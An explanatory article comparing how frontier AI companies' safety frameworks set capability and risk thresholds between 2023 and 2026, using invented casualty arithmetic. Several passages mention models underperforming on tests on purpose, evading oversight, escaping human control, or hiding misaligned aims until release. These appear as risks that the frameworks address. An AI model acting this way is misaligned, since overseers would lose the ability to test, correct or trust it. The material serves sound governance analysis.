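# How Frontier AI Safety Policies Moved from Capability Thresholds to Risk Criteria, 2024 to 2026

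## What is the difference between a capability threshold and a risk threshold?

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Since September 2023, the companies that build them have been publishing policies on how they look for severe dangers in a new model and what they will do if they find one. These dangers are mostly large-scale, such as help with biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks on infrastructure, and models that automate AI research or copy themselves beyond anyone's control. Each company has its own name for its policy (Responsible Scaling Policy, Preparedness Framework, Frontier Safety Framework), but the general term is frontier framework. Twelve companies had one by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a nonprofit that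 evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities.

A threshold in a frontier AI safety policy is a point that the company fixes in advance, beyond which it must add protection or stop. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, an OECD article, compares setting a threshold to deciding how many hot days make a heatwave. A capability threshold is a specified level of model ability, such as the ability to guide a novice through making a known pathogen. A risk threshold is a limit on harm itself, stated as a probability, a severity or both, such as a maximum yearly chance of an event that kills a thousand people.

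### Where capability sits inside risk

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) uses the common definition of risk, which combines the likelihood of an event with the severity of its harm. The likelihood is affected by what a model can do and by safeguards, which are any measures that make harm less likely. Developers monitor use, limit access, train models to refuse dangerous requests, and protect the model weights, the learned numbers that a thief could copy and run without any of the other protections. Residual risk is the risk that remains after safeguards.

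In an example with invented numbers, 200 people attempt some harmful act each year, and 0.1% of the attempts succeed without AI. A new model raises the success rate to 0.3%. The developer's safeguards stop 90% of the added successes, and each success kills 1,000 people.

- Added successes before safeguards: 200 × (0.3% − 0.1%) = 0.4 a year
- Added successes after safeguards: 0.4 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.04 a year
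- Added deaths to expect: 0.04 × 1,000 = 40 a year

An extra 0.04 events a year is about one extra attack every 25 years. The residual risk is the 40 expected deaths a year that the model adds to the 200 (0.2 successes) expected without it.

A capability threshold applies only to the step from 0.1% to 0.3%, while a risk threshold applies to the last line. The model is equally capable in every row of the table below, which is also invented, so every row gets the same result under a capability threshold.

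| Invented case | Attempts a year | Success rate | Successes stopped by safeguards | Deaths per success | Added deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 200 | 0.1% to 0.3% | 90% | 1,000 | 40 |
| Fewer attackers | 20 | 0.1% to 0.3% | 90% | 1,000 | 4 |
| Weaker safeguards | 200 | 0.1% to 0.3% | 50% | 1,000 | 200 |
| Deadlier act | 200 | 0.1% to 0.3% | 90% | 100,000 | 4,000 |

Regulators and developers can use the two kinds of threshold together. Suppose a regulator capped the added risk at 10 expected deaths a year. In the original example, the developer could meet the cap by improving its safeguards until they stopped 97.5% of added successes. Or it could derive a capability threshold from the cap. If safeguards stop 90% of added successes, the model may raise the success rate by no more than 0.05 percentage points, from 0.1% to 0.15%. That threshold depends on a guess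 about how many people try each year. If 400 try instead of 200, the permitted rise halves.

### The if-then form

The first frameworks used capability thresholds in conditional commitments. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, described the general form in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). If a model has capability X, the developer must have safeguards Y in place, and must delay deployment or development until they are. His main example of a "tripwire" is the ability to coach a malicious actor until that person has a substantial chance of producing and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. A developer may deploy a model with this ability only if a determined user would reliably fail to get the coaching, and may store it only if terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain the weights.

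The promise is appealing partly because people who disagree about AI can all sign it, from those who expect the dangerous ability next year to those who think it will never arrive. The skeptics expect to do little more than run tests.

The tests, called evaluations, are the weak point. In the ideal test Karnofsky describes, evaluators would give reasonably talented non-experts some money, basic equipment and the model, tell them to make the weapon, and compare their success with that of a control group without the model. This would measure the 0.1% and the 0.3% directly, but nobody can run it because it involves making and releasing weapons. Some proposed experiments instead have volunteers do comparable laboratory work with a harmless substitute. Far more often, evaluators ask the model questions about chemistry or biology that are strictly easier than the real task. A model that does badly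 on these questions probably cannot coach a weapon-maker, but doing well does not show that it can. Clumsy prompting can also hide an ability, and memorized answers can make a model appear to have one it lacks. Some companies therefore leave a buffer and act when the results suggest that the model is close to having the ability.

### The first three frameworks

Anthropic (2023) published the first framework on September 19, 2023. It defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modeled on biosafety levels, the US government's graded standards for handling dangerous pathogens. Each ASL pairs a description of dangerous abilities with the safeguards they require. Anthropic put its best model of the time, Claude 2, at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if access to it substantially increased the risk of deliberate catastrophe compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it passed half of a set of tasks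 testing whether it could operate and copy itself unaided. Anthropic left other companies' language models out of the baseline because it reasoned that a rival's dangerous model would not justify having one of its own. It said it would pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models.

A week later, METR, the nonprofit that had advised Anthropic and was then called ARC Evals, described the general approach in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). It said a developer should specify the level of capability it can handle safely with its current protections, and the conditions under which continuing would be too dangerous.

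OpenAI (2023) released its Preparedness Framework in beta on December 18. The framework assigned "risk levels" from low to critical in four categories: cybersecurity, weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), persuasion and model autonomy. However, it defined those levels by capabilities. "High" in the weapons category means that the model enables an expert to develop a novel threat, or gives anyone with basic training, such as an introductory biology course, meaningfully better help in making a threat. OpenAI would deploy only models rated medium or below after safeguards, and continue developing only those rated high or below.

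To find this "post-mitigation risk", OpenAI planned to run the same evaluations again on a version of the model with its safeguards in place. In the invented example, that would show how much of the model's help a user can still get at. It could not yield the 40 deaths, because the number of attackers and the toll of an attack never enter the calculation. (OpenAI's 2025 revision added five criteria that a risk must meet before the company tracks it.)

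Google DeepMind (2024) dropped the risk labels and built its Frontier Safety Framework of May 17, 2024 around "Critical Capability Levels", each one the minimal set of abilities a model needs to cause severe harm along some path the company had analyzed. Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024), in *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework*, presented it as preparation for risks beyond those of present-day models. Google DeepMind aimed to test its models each time effective compute, the training compute adjusted for better methods, grew sixfold. If a model came close to a level before the safeguards were ready, the company would pause deployment or development, or add protocols such as more precise tests. The Carnegie Endowment primer pointed out that the framework did not tie particular safeguards to particular levels.

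One line of that framework comes close to a risk threshold. At its second level of deployment safeguards, Google DeepMind aimed to keep the number of incidents "below a prespecified amount", but it did not publish an amount.

### The Seoul commitments

Governments had talked about risk more freely than the companies had. A UK government paper on emerging safety practices recommended that developers specify risk thresholds in advance and commit to mitigations at each one. On May 21, 2024, four days after Google DeepMind published its framework, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen organizations had agreed to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). They included Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and the Chinese developer Zhipu.ai. Four more companies joined later.

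Under the voluntary commitments, each signatory promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. The framework would set out the thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable", explain how the signatory chose them, and give examples of intolerable situations. The signatory would develop or deploy a model further only if it judged that residual risk would stay below the thresholds. If no mitigation could achieve this, it would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all".

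Read literally, the promise requires an estimate of residual risk and a limit to compare it with, much like the last line of the worked example. But the definition at the end of the text allows companies to base thresholds on model capabilities, estimates of risk, existing safeguards, the deployment context or other relevant factors, provided that someone can assess whether a model has breached them. A company could therefore comply with a list of capabilities and no estimate of risk, and capabilities remained the most common basis. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve frameworks published by December 2025, and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI still defines its risk tiers by model capabilities. In a footnote to the March 2025 edition of the same survey, METR noted that there was no consensus on what level of risk is acceptable.

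### The case for each

Developers favor capability thresholds because they can test for capabilities. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, a brief from an industry safety body, calls them an effective compromise. Limits on training compute are even easier to check, but some small models are dangerous and many large ones are harmless. Risk thresholds are the most direct basis for a decision because the goal is to prevent harm, and a capability threshold alone can fail to account for how people will use a model after release. But risk is hard to estimate. Aviation regulators can cap the probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour because they have accident data and understand well how aircraft fail. AI developers have no comparable record, and AI systems may fail in ways nobody has seen.

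Testability is a weaker argument for capability thresholds than it looks, at least for those of 2023. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* proposes a sensible standard for risk thresholds: evaluators with the same resources should reach the same verdict on the same model. The early capability thresholds also do badly by that standard. The Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling AI Safely*, a review of the Anthropic and OpenAI documents, objected that reasonable people would disagree about what counts as "meaningfully improved assistance" or a "substantial" increase in risk. Test scores are easy to get, but deciding whether a score amounts to "substantial" takes judgment, and a company that faces expensive safeguards has a reason to decide that it does not.

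### Three levels of quantification

The early frameworks do contain numbers. What matters is what each number measures, and there are three possibilities.

One is a severity anchor, a number that sets how much harm counts. Anthropic's policy defines a catastrophe by example as "thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage". This corresponds to the 1,000 deaths per success in the invented case. A severity anchor determines which events the policy covers, but not how often they may happen.

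The next kind of threshold is a number for a measurable proxy for danger. Anthropic's autonomy test is the most exact example from 2023. A model passes a task if it succeeds at least once in ten tries, and it reaches the threshold when it passes half the tasks. For its "medium" cybersecurity level, OpenAI suggested a model that more than doubles an operator's speed on key tasks. Google DeepMind suggested a tripling in the pace of algorithmic progress for its first AI research level.

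The last is a number for the likelihood of harm, such as the 0.04 events a year in the example, or a stated maximum for that likelihood, called a likelihood tolerance. None of the three companies included either in its first framework. The Federation of American Scientists noted at the time that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had stated its acceptable risk in terms of likelihood and severity. It urged both to do so quantitatively, but conceded that nobody yet had a sound method for measuring the risk. Anthropic did plan to consider how likely different attacks were, but only to decide which ones to work on first. Without a likelihood number, an outsider can check whether a model passed a test but not whether the risk is below any limit.

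### Timeline

All three companies have since revised their frameworks.

- September 19, 2023: Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 1.0
- September 26, 2023: METR, then ARC Evals, general definition of a responsible scaling policy
- December 18, 2023: OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (Beta)
- May 17, 2024: Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework 1.0
- May 21, 2024: Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit
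- October 15, 2024: Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), first major revision
- February 4, 2025: Google DeepMind (2025), Frontier Safety Framework 2.0
- April 15, 2025: OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, Version 2
- May 14, 2025: Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025)
- September 22, 2025: Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.0* (2025)
- February 24, 2026: Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0
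- April 17, 2026: Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026)

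## What do Meta's and OpenAI's criteria require a risk to be?

Meta (2025) published its Frontier AI Framework on February 3, 2025, shortly before the French summit that the Seoul signatories had accepted as their deadline. Meta worked backwards from a list of disasters, whereas Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had based their first frameworks on what a model can do.

Meta calls each disaster on the list a "catastrophic outcome". For each one, it describes threat scenarios, or ways particular people could use a model to bring the outcome about, and names the enabling capabilities the model would need. One outcome is the spread of known, medium-impact biological and chemical weapons to people of low or moderate skill. In one scenario for this outcome, a small cell of such people becomes able to carry out complex laboratory procedures consistently. To help them, a model would have to reproduce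 complete laboratory protocols and interpret scientific images and data.

The 2025 list has six outcomes, three in biology and chemistry and three in cybersecurity. Two of the biology and chemistry outcomes involve more skilled people and more dangerous weapons than the other one. The cybersecurity outcomes are the automated takeover of a well-defended corporate network, the automated discovery and use of unknown software flaws, and large-scale fraud.

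Meta starts with outcomes rather than capabilities mainly because capabilities keep changing, while the outcomes people want to prevent stay much the same. It also wanted to avoid "over-ascribing risk" to a model just for having a certain ability, since most abilities also have good uses. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) calls such limits "outcome-based thresholds" and cites as an advantage that they link a model to the eventual harm.

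### Meta's four criteria

A risk gets onto Meta's list only if it meets all four criteria.

- Plausible: Meta can identify a causal pathway to the outcome and define "one or more simulatable threat scenarios along that pathway".
- Catastrophic: the effects would be "large scale, devastating, and potentially irreversible".
- Net new: nobody can currently bring about the outcome as described "with existing tools and resources". The description can include the scale, the kind of attacker and the cost.
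- Instantaneous or irremediable: once the outcome happens, its impacts are "immediately felt, or inevitable due to a lack of feasible measures to remediate".

Meta requires a scenario to be "simulatable" because it wants to run each one as a test, so a danger that nobody can stage in a test fails the first criterion. None of the four criteria depends on likelihood. A pathway that someone might complete once in ten thousand years is as plausible, in this sense, as one that someone might complete next month. Meta gives no figure for "catastrophic".

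The third criterion, that a risk be net new, can include an old crime that has become cheaper. Meta's scenario is an automated scam that costs significantly less than the same service on the black market.

### The "uniquely enable" test

Meta then rates each model as moderate, high or critical. A model is critical if it would "uniquely enable" at least one threat scenario and Meta cannot mitigate the risk, in which case Meta stops development. A model is high if it gives significant uplift on the tasks an attacker needs to do, without enabling a whole scenario. Meta may release a moderate model but will not release a high one.

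A model is "uniquely enabling" only if the scenario "would not occur without this particular model". In the invented example used earlier, 0.1% of attempts at some harmful act succeed without AI. Since the act already happens occasionally, on a literal reading no model could uniquely enable it, even one that raised the success rate a hundredfold. The words "this particular model" narrow the test further. If a rival has already released a comparable model, attackers could use that one instead. Meta's definition of an uplift study has the same effect, because the control group may use existing AI models along with textbooks and the internet.

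Meta justifies the test by arguing that each scenario is an essential step on the route to catastrophe. If the model does not uniquely enable that step, then the step "is still a barrier" and the catastrophe cannot happen through the model. This does not quite follow, because a model may fail to uniquely enable a step that attackers can already complete by other means, in which case the step is not a barrier to them.

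If a model appears to enable a scenario, Meta pauses development and looks for other barriers further along the route. If it finds one, it adds a new scenario to the framework and repeats its assessments, and the model's risk level can drop to high. This makes some sense, because an attacker has to get past every barrier, but it also lets Meta change its criteria after a model has met them.

These ratings contain no quantities, although they are called "risk thresholds". Meta wrote in a footnote that the science of evaluation is not robust enough to give "definitive quantitative metrics for uplift", so experts deliberate and senior managers approve the result. *Meta Frontier AI Framework*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticized the commitment as "very high-level" and said the bar for the cyber outcomes seemed very high.

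### Meta's 2026 revision

Meta replaced the framework in April 2026, announcing the change in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). The new document, Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, keeps the four criteria. The only real change is to "net new", which is now judged against what people can do with existing tools "but without access to general-purpose AI". Under the older wording, a danger could have stopped qualifying once existing AI models posed it.

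The test for the ratings changed much more. A model is now rated high if its deployment could "substantially contribute" to a threat scenario, which means only that it is "a material factor". The model that tripled the success rate would now be rated high. But Meta also relaxed the measures tied to the ratings, from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations" for high and from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations" for critical. Models will get the higher ratings more easily, but the ratings no longer prevent development or release if Meta can show that its safeguards reduce the risk to moderate. "Uniquely enable" remains in one part of the critical threshold.

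Meta will keep developing a critical model only if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels". It does not say what those levels are, but it gives some numbers for safeguards. On BioTIER, a test of how a model handles questions that could support biological weapons work, Meta's example criterion is a safe response or refusal at least 80% of the time, and at least 40% of the time when an attacker uses typical tricks to get around refusals. A model could therefore give unsafe answers to 60% of the attacked questions and still pass. Meta calls the figures illustrative and says it may raise them for riskier deployments. They correspond to the share of added successes that safeguards stop in the invented example, and do not measure how many people will try or how many will die.

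The 2026 version also adds loss of control, which means that people can no longer direct, modify, contain or shut down an AI system and cannot feasibly regain that power. This risk fits awkwardly into a framework that begins with outcomes, because neither of the two outcomes Meta lists is itself a harm to anyone outside the company. They are the loss of Meta's ability to evaluate a model before deployment and the loss of its ability to monitor a model in operation. Meta explains that many of the eventual harms may not be foreseeable. It assumes that catastrophic harm would follow sooner or later, and it watches for these earlier failures, which it can test for.

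### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI released version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) on April 15, 2025, ten weeks after Meta released the first version of its framework. In a footnote, OpenAI credits Meta's framework with partly informing its criteria. OpenAI uses these criteria to choose its Tracked Categories, the areas of capability in which it tests each covered model and prepares safeguards in advance. An area qualifies if it creates a risk that is plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable.

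A risk is "plausible" if it is possible "to identify a causal pathway for a severe harm" that frontier AI enables. Someone must be able to describe the steps and show how each leads to the next, but the harm doesn't need to have a fair chance of happening, as the word usually implies. The same pathway therefore counts as plausible whether there are two attackers a year or 200.

OpenAI dropped Meta's requirement that the scenario can be simulated and made "measurable" a separate criterion. To meet it, OpenAI only has to be able to build or adopt tests of capabilities that "closely track the potential for the severe harm". It does not have to measure the harm or its probability. In the invented example, only the rise from 0.1% to 0.3% would need a test, and a set of laboratory questions would be enough as a proxy.

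A risk is "severe" if a plausible threat model, meaning an account of who would do what, ends in severe harm. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This criterion adds a minimum amount of harm to the pathway but still doesn't specify how often that harm would have to be expected.

To decide whether a harm is "net new", OpenAI compares it with what people could do without frontier AI, using tools available as of 2021, the year before ChatGPT came out. If the baseline instead moved forward with the industry, each generation of models would make the next seem to add little harm. Meta adopted a similar exclusion a year later.

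OpenAI's "instantaneous or irremediable" criterion has almost the same wording as Meta's, and OpenAI gives no reason for it. The obvious reason is that a company can respond to a harm after it starts if the harm builds slowly and people can undo it.

### What the criteria kept and what they removed

The two companies' criteria are nearly identical, but their lists of risk areas differ. The table shows which areas each framework treats as a full category with thresholds ("yes"), sets aside for further study ("research"), or leaves out.

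| Area | OpenAI, December 2023 | Meta, February 2025 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Meta, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Yes | No | Research | Research |
| Cyberattacks | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI self-improvement | Within model autonomy | No | Yes | Within loss of control |
| Autonomous replication | Within model autonomy | No | Research | Research |
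| Evading tests or oversight | Deception, within persuasion | No | Research | Yes |
| Persuasion | Yes | Scams only | No | Scams only |

Persuasion was the most disputed category that OpenAI removed. In its 2023 beta, a model was high-risk if its content was as persuasive as "a country-wide change agent", and critical if it could get almost anyone to act against their natural interest. In version 2, OpenAI argues that many persuasion risks need society-wide solutions. It handles the rest through its Model Spec (the published rules for how its models should behave), limits on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

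OpenAI also wrote that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion", without naming the criterion they fail. The sentence refers back to the definition of severe harm, which covers deaths, injuries and economic damage. A manipulated election might cause none of these directly. Meta covers part of this subject through its fraud outcome because scams cost money.

Persuasion has since returned in a separate OpenAI policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the EU (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI calls the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. The new policy lists "harmful manipulation", including election interference, among its four risk categories, but sets out tiers only for the other three. OpenAI describes its approach to manipulation as exploratory and thinks monitoring after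 release may suit the problem better than testing before it.

OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological risks to its new Research Categories, for which it promises to develop threat models and tests. The expertise needed to build a working nuclear weapon is classified, and OpenAI says nobody can fully study the subject outside a classified setting. It also points to physical obstacles such as getting fissile material. The first reason means, in effect, that the risks fail the requirement to be measurable, which has little to do with how severe the harm would be. OpenAI thinks nuclear risks are likely to be much more severe than radiological ones.

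OpenAI split its old "model autonomy" category into three and began to track only AI self-improvement, the part that concerns speeding up AI research. The other two, acting alone over long periods and surviving or replicating without help, became research categories because their threat models were not mature enough. OpenAI called the risk from self-improvement plausible, net new and potentially irremediable, and described its consequences as "hard-to-predict". That is a loose reading of a rule that requires an identifiable pathway to thousands of deaths. OpenAI describes AI progress so fast that its own oversight cannot keep up, which is a reason to worry about every other category.

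Version 2 also removed the "low" and "medium" levels, which OpenAI said had played no operational part in its work. Under the beta, however, "medium" was the highest level at which a model could be deployed. Version 2 replaced that limit with a judgment about whether the safeguards are good enough.

### High, Critical and the two reports

OpenAI defines its two remaining levels, High and Critical, in terms of risk. A High capability significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm. A Critical capability presents a meaningful risk of a new kind of threat "with no ready precedent". But the thresholds OpenAI wrote from these definitions all describe what a model can do.

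| Category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives people with a basic technical background meaningful help, compared with 2021 tools, that enables them to create known threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carries out the whole making of a regulated or new biological threat without human intervention |
| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks to scaling up attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention, or plans and executes new kinds of attack from a general goal |
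| AI self-improvement | Has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Is a superhuman research agent, or produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months running |

OpenAI changed the level of some abilities between the beta and version 2 of its Preparedness Framework. In the beta, a model was High if it enabled an expert to develop any novel weapon threat, and Critical if it enabled anyone to create a known one. In version 2, a novel threat counts only if it is "highly dangerous", and a model that enables one is Critical. A model that helps novices create known threats is High.

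OpenAI's policy mixes risk criteria with capability thresholds. Its five risk criteria determine which areas matter, and a capability then triggers the safeguards. When OpenAI's *Path to Astra* named the first Critical model in September 2026, it gave as the reason that Astra met the cybersecurity capability threshold.

A High model must have adequate safeguards before OpenAI deploys it, and a Critical model must also have them during development. When OpenAI published version 2, it had not yet worked out safeguards for Critical models, and it committed to halt further development of such a model until it had.

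OpenAI's process relies on two internal reports. One, the Capabilities Report, collects the test results. Most come from automated tests with preset scores that indicate a model may have crossed a threshold. OpenAI can add "deep dives", such as expert attempts to misuse the model or studies in a real laboratory. The Safety Advisory Group, a body of OpenAI leaders, then decides whether the model has reached the threshold. It judges the evidence as a whole and is not bound by the scores.

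OpenAI assesses residual risk in its Safeguards Report, which sets out each way severe harm could occur in the planned deployment, the safeguards against it, the evidence that they work, and the risk left over. The report replaced the beta's method of rerunning the capability tests on the protected model, a method OpenAI now calls flawed. Safeguards usually hold when a user just asks a dangerous question, so the old method would have made a model look safe even if a determined user could trick it into answering.

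OpenAI can argue that a model is safe from malicious users because they cannot get dangerous help from it, because monitoring will catch them in time, or because the people with access would not misuse it. In the invented example, the first two conditions raise the share of attacks stopped, and the third lowers the number of attempts. The Safeguards Report can therefore cover much of what a capability threshold leaves out.

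OpenAI's framework sets no numerical limit on how much risk is acceptable. Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and the Safety Advisory Group assesses whether they do, considering, among other things, the risk that rival companies' models already pose. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk, although the company's board of directors can reverse that decision.

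### Do the criteria leave out the wrong risks?

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that OpenAI's policy covers only dangers that someone has already named and learned to measure. He called the approach of "only defend against moves I can lay out in detail" doomed. His main examples are autonomous replication, for which he thought evidence of real ability was already arriving, and the "unknown unknowns" of the 2023 beta, which included a standing process for finding new kinds of catastrophic risk. Under version 2, OpenAI still reviews its list of risks periodically but no longer has a separate category for unidentified ones. Mowshowitz considers adding a risk after someone has identified it completely different from having such a category.

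He objects to excluding persuasion under the last criterion, "instantaneous or irremediable." He takes this to be the only technical ground for the exclusion, though OpenAI's wording points at least as much to the definition of severe harm. He accepts that it is reasonable to leave out a harm people can deal with after it starts. But he argues that a very persuasive model could talk people out of dealing with the harm, and could also convince them that the model was not very persuasive. Persuasion at that level would be irremediable in OpenAI's own sense. The exclusion therefore holds only for the milder persuasion of current models, and a policy meant to prepare for later models should not rest on it.

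The best defense of OpenAI's criteria is that a threshold is useless if nobody can tell when a model has crossed it. OpenAI also places immature risks in Research Categories, which come with possible responses. For example, if a model might be deliberately underperforming in tests, OpenAI can assume a conservative upper bound on its real ability. In AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, Zach Stein-Perlman agreed with both removals that Mowshowitz regretted. Dropping persuasion seemed right to him, and he wrote that the "unknown unknowns" category had never made sense and that OpenAI had ignored it anyway.

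The defense works for thresholds but is weaker for the release decision, which already depends on a committee's holistic judgment. That committee could weigh a danger it cannot test for, such as help with a nuclear weapon, alongside those it can, but Version 2 does not require it to.

Mowshowitz had a narrower complaint about OpenAI's self-improvement thresholds. The second version of Critical applies only after several months of progress at five times the 2024 pace. In OpenAI's example, a generation of models takes four weeks at that pace, so about three generations would arrive in three months, before the threshold was met. He thought four or more were likely, since each generation would speed up the next. OpenAI labels this version a lagging indicator and intends the superhuman research agent criterion to give earlier warning. Mowshowitz also asked why OpenAI uses 2024 as the baseline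 for High, because he thought its models were already very close to High by the 2021 baseline it uses for biology.

### How safe is "sufficiently"?

Stein-Perlman thought version 2 clearly better than the beta, with a more sensible account of how tests and safeguards fit together. His main objection was that it doesn't state how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work. He argued that "sufficiently minimize" risk would be the right standard for a model of any ability, so it doesn't specify what a High model needs. The biology threshold is similarly vague, since it could mean enabling 0.01% of novices to make a weapon or all of them. In the invented example, the rise to 0.3% would be an emergency under the first reading and could be ignored under the second.

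OpenAI said in its announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), that the update brought stronger requirements for what "sufficiently minimize" means in practice. An appendix to the framework partly supports this. It suggests ways to measure each safeguard, such as how much effort a tester needs to get past the model's refusals and how long OpenAI takes to fix a known way around them. OpenAI also says it will set an "efficacy threshold" for every safeguard, but it published none of these thresholds and describes the measures as illustrative.

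METR noted in March 2025 that there was no consensus on acceptable risk, so a developer could answer that it has no agreed figure to adopt. A company can still publish a passing mark for its safeguards without that consensus, as Meta did in 2026 with its BioTIER percentages, even if the mark is low.

The gap matters most for misaligned models, which pursue aims their developers did not intend. OpenAI's framework lets the company argue that such a model is safe on any one of several grounds, including that it behaved well in testing. Stein-Perlman replied that a model deliberately hiding its aims could act badly so rarely that no test would catch it, and then do so after release. The framework does not specify how much evidence would settle this.

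In August 2026, OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it now requires stronger evidence of aligned behavior throughout training and needs a broader approach than the current Preparedness Framework. In November it began a pilot, described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, in which four outside organizations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) assess its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring systems. These assessors can test whether the evidence is sound, but under version 2 of the framework, OpenAI's leadership still decides how much evidence is enough.

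## How do Google DeepMind and NVIDIA judge whether a risk is acceptable?

Google DeepMind, like OpenAI, leaves the final judgment to its own people, but it has published more of the factors they consider. NVIDIA scores each hazard from 1 to 64. Neither company's framework states how likely a severe harm may be before the company must withhold a model.

### What counts as a critical capability

The first version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, in May 2024, set Critical Capability Levels (CCLs) for autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine learning R&D, meaning research that improves AI itself. In version 2.0, Google DeepMind (2025) recommended a level of security for each CCL and set a standard procedure for adding safeguards. Version 3.0 added a CCL for harmful manipulation. It also expanded the assessment to include an explicit decision on whether a risk is acceptable, as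 Flynn, King and Dragan explained in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (2025).

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), currently at version 3.1, defines a critical capability level (CCL) as a capability level at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm "absent mitigation measures". A model reaches the CCL for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if it helps people with low to medium resources enough to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI.

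Applying this capability threshold requires a risk estimate, because expected harm depends on likelihood and severity. In the earlier invented example, the same model would add 40, 400 or 40,000 expected deaths a year before safeguards, depending on the number of attackers and how deadly the act is. These cases could fall on different sides of Google DeepMind's threshold. Safeguards don't affect the assessment at this stage. However, the framework gives no figure for "severe", and experts have to judge how many attackers there would be.

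Version 3.1 also introduced Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs), which cover harm that is significant but not severe. One is for weapons, and the other is for models with enough awareness of their situation and enough ability to get around basic oversight that Google DeepMind "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control".

### How Google DeepMind reaches a decision

Google DeepMind assesses a new frontier model against these levels before its first external release. It reassesses a later version only if that version is meaningfully more capable and the change could undermine the original case for accepting the risk. It also sets an "alert threshold" slightly below each CCL to identify models that may reach the CCL before the next assessment.

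What happens next depends on the result.

| Result of the assessment | What makes the risk acceptable | Uses that need adequate safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| No CCL or TCL reached | Nothing further | None |
| Misuse CCL or TCL reached | Safeguards reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level, and security is adequate | External release |
| Machine learning R&D CCL reached | The same, taking into account how the model tends to behave | External release and high-risk internal use |
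| Stealth and situational awareness TCL reached | The same, or the model is very unlikely to have the tendencies that would make it dangerous | External release and high-risk internal use |

The first row is a pure capability threshold, because a model below every level is automatically acceptable. Google DeepMind assesses risk only after a model reaches one of the levels. For misuse, it then considers how well the safeguards work, how widely it will release the model, what other public models can already do, and how often people have attempted this kind of misuse. If the model has reached a CCL, the company also writes a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is low enough.

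Google DeepMind's framework allows external release "only after the appropriate governance function determines the residual risk to be acceptable". It does not name this function, whereas OpenAI says who decides. The governance section is a single paragraph that mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews with procedures for escalation. The standard is also circular, because safeguards are adequate if they have reduced the increase in the likelihood of harm "to an acceptable level". Google DeepMind acknowledges that its assessments involve some subjective analysis, and says safeguards should be proportionate, "balancing safety with innovation".

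*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, welcomed the TCLs and the stronger security standard but objected that the governance section is thin and that the framework still relies on internal judgment with limited external accountability. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an audit of twelve developers, found similar gaps elsewhere, and most of the developers do not make clear who has the final say or a veto.

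### The comparison with rival models

Google DeepMind's most contestable consideration is what other companies have already released. Google reasons that its own release is less likely to add much risk if a rival's public model is equally capable and has weaker safeguards.

Suppose a rival has released a model with the same abilities as the one in the invented example, but its safeguards stop only half of the added successes. That model adds 200 expected deaths a year. Google DeepMind's safeguards stop 90%, so its model would add 40 if it were the only one available. But attackers could use the rival's model instead, so the marginal risk of releasing Google DeepMind's model is close to zero. The same reasoning applies under Meta's "uniquely enable" test.

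This reasoning is correct for a single developer, since withholding the second model would save almost nobody. But if every developer reasons this way, the total stays at 200 or more, and the company with the weakest safeguards sets the standard for the rest. The 2025 audit warned that measuring risk relative to competitors could weaken standards collectively over time.

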